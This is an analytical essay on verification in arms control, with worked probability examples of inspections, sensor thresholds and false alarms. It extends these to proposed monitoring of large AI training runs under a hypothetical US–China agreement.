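Krass (1985), in *Verification*, asked how much verification is enough. Some people, he wrote, worry only about violations that would matter militarily, while others want to catch every breach of a treaty's text. He thought a third group set a standard so high that it ruled out arms control altogether. Krass preferred the military standard because it is less vulnerable to ambiguous evidence and false alarms.

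He also showed how hard it is to defend in public. Under one proposal for a ban on producing nuclear explosive material, monitoring was adequate if it would probably detect secret production greater than 10 percent of the American stockpile over ten years. That standard allowed a cheating country to produce about 1 percent of the stockpile a year, which was 1 tonne of plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, expected a president who called this adequate to end up on the front page of the New York Times.

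How much the loss matters also depends on how many weapons a state already has. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* argues that material for 30 extra weapons would not entirely upset the balance between states with large arsenals, but material for one or two would matter a great deal in a state that had none.

Krass's most useful point for sensor design is that one observation can support opposite conclusions. He describes a scheme in which a state moves missiles among many shelters and opens some at random for the other side's satellites. Suppose there are 1,000 shelters, the treaty allows 100 missiles, and 50 shelters are opened. An honest host with 100 missiles would show five on average, and a host with 140 would show seven. The chance of the satellites seeing exactly six is roughly 16 percent in both cases, so people who trusted the host and people who didn't will both feel confirmed.

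Coe and Vaynman criticise Krass's generation for underrating how much inspections can endanger the host. But their model doesn't give negotiators a detection probability to demand, because that depends on what each side expects from a war. Krass wrote in *Conclusion*, the book's last chapter, that there is no general answer to how high it should be.

### A search for a less revealing inspection

In 1992 the US Defense Nuclear Agency asked a team of experts whether instruments could improve on START's warhead inspections. Under START, inspectors looked at a missile's front end and counted the reentry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The host country could cover the cones first. The procedure kept a Peacekeeper missile out of service for about three days.

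*Reentry Vehicle On-Site Inspection Technology Study* (Abe, 1994) compared radiation detectors, acoustic devices and gravity sensors with the visual method. It found "no clear indication" that any of them would remove the concerns about intrusiveness or disruption. Savings were also unlikely, since most of the cost came from having inspectors on site.

The plain covers were hard to improve on because, under the treaty, inspectors only had to check whether a missile carried more warheads than declared. If a missile could carry eight and had five, the host could use hard covers that hid the difference. A radiation scanner would reveal that there were five, and a gamma-ray scanner might also record a spectrum that gave away design details. Nearly every instrument therefore needed software to hide what it had measured. One exception was a proposed but untested detector, nicknamed the "elephant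 gun", that would measure a single position through a thick shield and confirm that it was empty.

The team assumed that software could hide the excess data, and recommended research to find out whether it could. It had too little data to estimate any instrument's false alarm rate. Its finding is therefore a judgment of immature instruments against a good manual method, and it predates most of the work on information barriers. The team did see one advantage in radiation detectors, which can tell a nuclear warhead from an object of the same shape. It also considered the INF method of comparing neutron readings with a benchmark, which it found less convincing technically but possibly easier to negotiate.

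### Few sharp looks or many blurred ones

At Votkinsk the Americans could have eight canisters opened each year. Suppose that 40 canisters left the plant in a year, an invented figure, and that the inspectors chose the eight at random. If one canister held an illegal missile, they would find it with a probability of 8 ÷ 40, or 20 percent. If four did, the chance of missing all four would be

(32 ÷ 40) × (31 ÷ 39) × (30 ÷ 38) × (29 ÷ 37) = 0.39

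so the inspectors would find at least one about 61 percent of the time.

Now suppose they scan every canister with a blurred instrument that sometimes fails to recognise an illegal missile.

| Method | Chance of finding a single illegal missile | Chance of finding at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| Eight random openings | 20% | 61% |
| Scan of all 40, recognising 10% of illegal missiles | 10% | 34% |
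| Scan of all 40, recognising 20% | 20% | 59% |
| Scan of all 40, recognising 50% | 50% | 94% |
| Scan of all 40, recognising 90% | 90% | More than 99.9% |

Inspectors open a fifth of the canisters, so the scan detects more once it recognises more than about a fifth of illegal missiles. A poor sensor that runs all the time can therefore detect more than an excellent one that rarely runs. But the last column assumes that the scanner's mistakes are independent. A host that has learned to fool the scanner can fool it four times, though it can't prepare for a random opening.

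Using both methods together is better still. If the scan recognises half of the illegal missiles and wrongly flags a tenth of the lawful ones, it will raise about four false alarms a year. The inspectors can open those canisters to settle the alarms, and use the other four openings on canisters that passed. That raises the chance of finding a single illegal missile to about 56 percent and leaves almost no alarms unresolved. The INF neutron inspections worked in much the same way.

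Governments have argued fiercely over how many inspections to allow. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. If 30 unexplained tremors occurred in a year and one was a secret test, inspecting three tremors at random would find it 10 percent of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 23 percent of the time. Inspectors would do better by going to the most suspicious tremors. Still, neither number guaranteed detection, which supports Daley's view that both were political judgments about how much doubt was tolerable.

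### Misses or false alarms

An invented example shows how blurring a sensor causes more misses and false alarms. Suppose lawful objects give an average reading of 100 and banned ones 130, and readings scatter around each average in a bell curve. A sharp sensor has a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of its readings fall within 10 of the average. A blurred sensor has a standard deviation of 20, so the two curves overlap much more.

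| How the parties set the threshold | Sharp sensor | Blurred sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway, at 115 | Misses 7%, falsely flags 7% | Misses 23%, falsely flags 23% |
| To falsely flag only 1% | Misses 25% | Misses 80% |
| To miss only 5% | Falsely flags 9% | Falsely flags 56% |

With the blurred sensor and the halfway threshold, 40 lawful canisters would produce about nine false alarms a year, more than the eight openings could resolve. Averaging four blurred readings would bring the scatter back to 10 if the errors were independent.

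A less precise sensor protects more of an honest host's secrets, but it also exposes the host to more false accusations. Coe and Vaynman say in a footnote that occasional false alarms would not change their results much, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more common, because a host that complies may be punished anyway.

### Samples and delay

An inspector who checks records can often make up for a weak test by checking more of them. If 1 percent of a host's records are illegal (again an invented figure), 300 random samples will include at least one illegal record about 95 percent of the time. If the check recognises only 60 percent of the illegal records it sees, the chance of catching at least one falls to 84 percent, and raising the sample to 500 brings it back to 95 percent. An inspector at a missile plant that ships only 40 canisters can't do the same, because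 there are no more than 40 to check.

A limit can also delay detection. Suppose a secret AI training run takes 90 days and a limited sensor has an independent 3 percent chance of noticing it each day. The inspector has only a 60 percent chance of catching the run in the first 30 days, though the chance rises to 94 percent by the last day. Daley argues that catching a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. A few weeks' delay often matters less for missiles, because inspectors can still look for the missile.

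### Limited monitoring between Washington and Beijing

Daley applies these problems to an imagined agreement under which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a set amount of computing, and neither could carry out such a run unmonitored. The agreement would only reduce surprise, not cap what they build. Daley thinks it is plausible if neither side expects a small lead to last.

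Daley's main worry is that each remedy worsens another problem. A host that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of spying. Better AI makes this worse, because an analyst can combine narrow reports with satellite pictures, hiring records and power use, and repeat the analysis years later with better tools.

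He proposes that monitoring should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and let the host verify what a device collected, kept and passed on. He calls this filterability and admits that nobody knows whether it would work against a state. He also wants both sides to test how much the equipment detects and leaks before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists did this for the test-ban treaty, but it took them two decades.

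The older cases suggest that the spiral isn't inevitable, since experts settled the dispute over the Votkinsk scanner in five days. But they could check the scanner against a specification, which an AI agreement might not have.

### The cases side by side

The AI arrangements in this table are proposals, and no state has yet used the test-ban or warhead instruments in a treaty inspection.

| Case | Where the limit sits | Who can check it | What stays hidden | What the inspector could miss | After a disputed result |
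|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk X-ray scanner | Position of the detectors, speed of the railcar, two strips of the image | Host, by timing and measuring the beam | The middle of the motor | Missiles that leave while the scanner is out of use | Rescan, or open the canister |
| INF neutron detector | The detector ignores energy | Host, by buying one and examining the others | Isotopes and design | A banned missile with warheads removed | Host opens the canister |
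| Open Skies cameras | Minimum height | All parties at certification, host before a flight | Detail much finer than 30 cm | Small objects, and anything covered in time | Repeat the test over a target, then go to the commission |
| Test-ban spectrometer | Software shows 17 isotopes | Host, mainly through documents and seals | Traces of other nuclear work | Faint debris, or a test on closed ground | Experts could decrypt the stored spectrum |
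| Enrichment monitor | Placed after the pumps, one figure for several cascades | Operator, by seeing where it sits | Performance of single cascades | Uranium that bypasses the pipe | Laboratory samples |
| Warhead detector | Processing, with a yes or no as output | Both, by examining spare copies | Mass, shape and isotopes | A fake that falls within the tolerance | Repeat the measurement, with little else to discuss |
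| Data center camera | Coarse pixels | Host, with a card of black and white bars | Faces, labels and cabling | Chips swapped inside a closed server | Visit and check serial numbers |
| Hall power meter | Averages over half a second | Host, with a load that switches on and off | Detail within a training step | Disguised training, and which model runs | An inquiry, with no agreed procedure |
| Network tap | Sends only hashes | Host, by recomputing them | The content of the traffic | Data that go around the tap | Host produces the data behind the hash |
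| Bandwidth limit | Caps or counts traffic | Host, by sending a file of known size | All content | Training that needs little traffic | No agreed procedure |
| Guarded room | Releases only a verdict | Both, by watching the output | Customers' text and model weights | Rare violations | No verdict until both sides investigate |

### Lines that both sides can measure

The easiest disputes to settle were about quantities that both sides could measure again. If two states disagreed about an Open Skies camera, they could fly it over the bars a second time. With a network tap, both sides could likewise recheck whether a hash matches, so the host wouldn't have to trust the inspector's opinion and could easily expose a false accusation.

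Rules that need judgment caused more trouble. The dispute at Votkinsk concerned whether the machine had an improper function, not the size of the motor. A test-ban team might have to persuade a host that it needs to enter a particular building, and an AI auditor might have to decide whether a customer was planning a fraud. More measurements would not settle these questions. The Carnegie Endowment notes that courts rarely weigh verification evidence, which usually goes to the media, a treaty's political bodies or the UN Security Council.

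Even though a warhead detector applies an exact threshold, a "no" from it is nearly as hard to discuss as a matter of opinion. When the parties cannot safely look inside, they need a more reliable sensor, but the limits that protect the secret make the sensor's reliability harder to prove.

A number may also measure the wrong thing. An SS-25's second stage had a fixed size, so inspectors could answer the treaty's question directly by measuring it. Daley warns that an agreed amount of computing is only a proxy for what a model can do. Better training methods could produce a more capable model from a training run below the threshold, and some systems improve by computing longer when they answer. The parties would have to keep adjusting the threshold, which would again take judgment.
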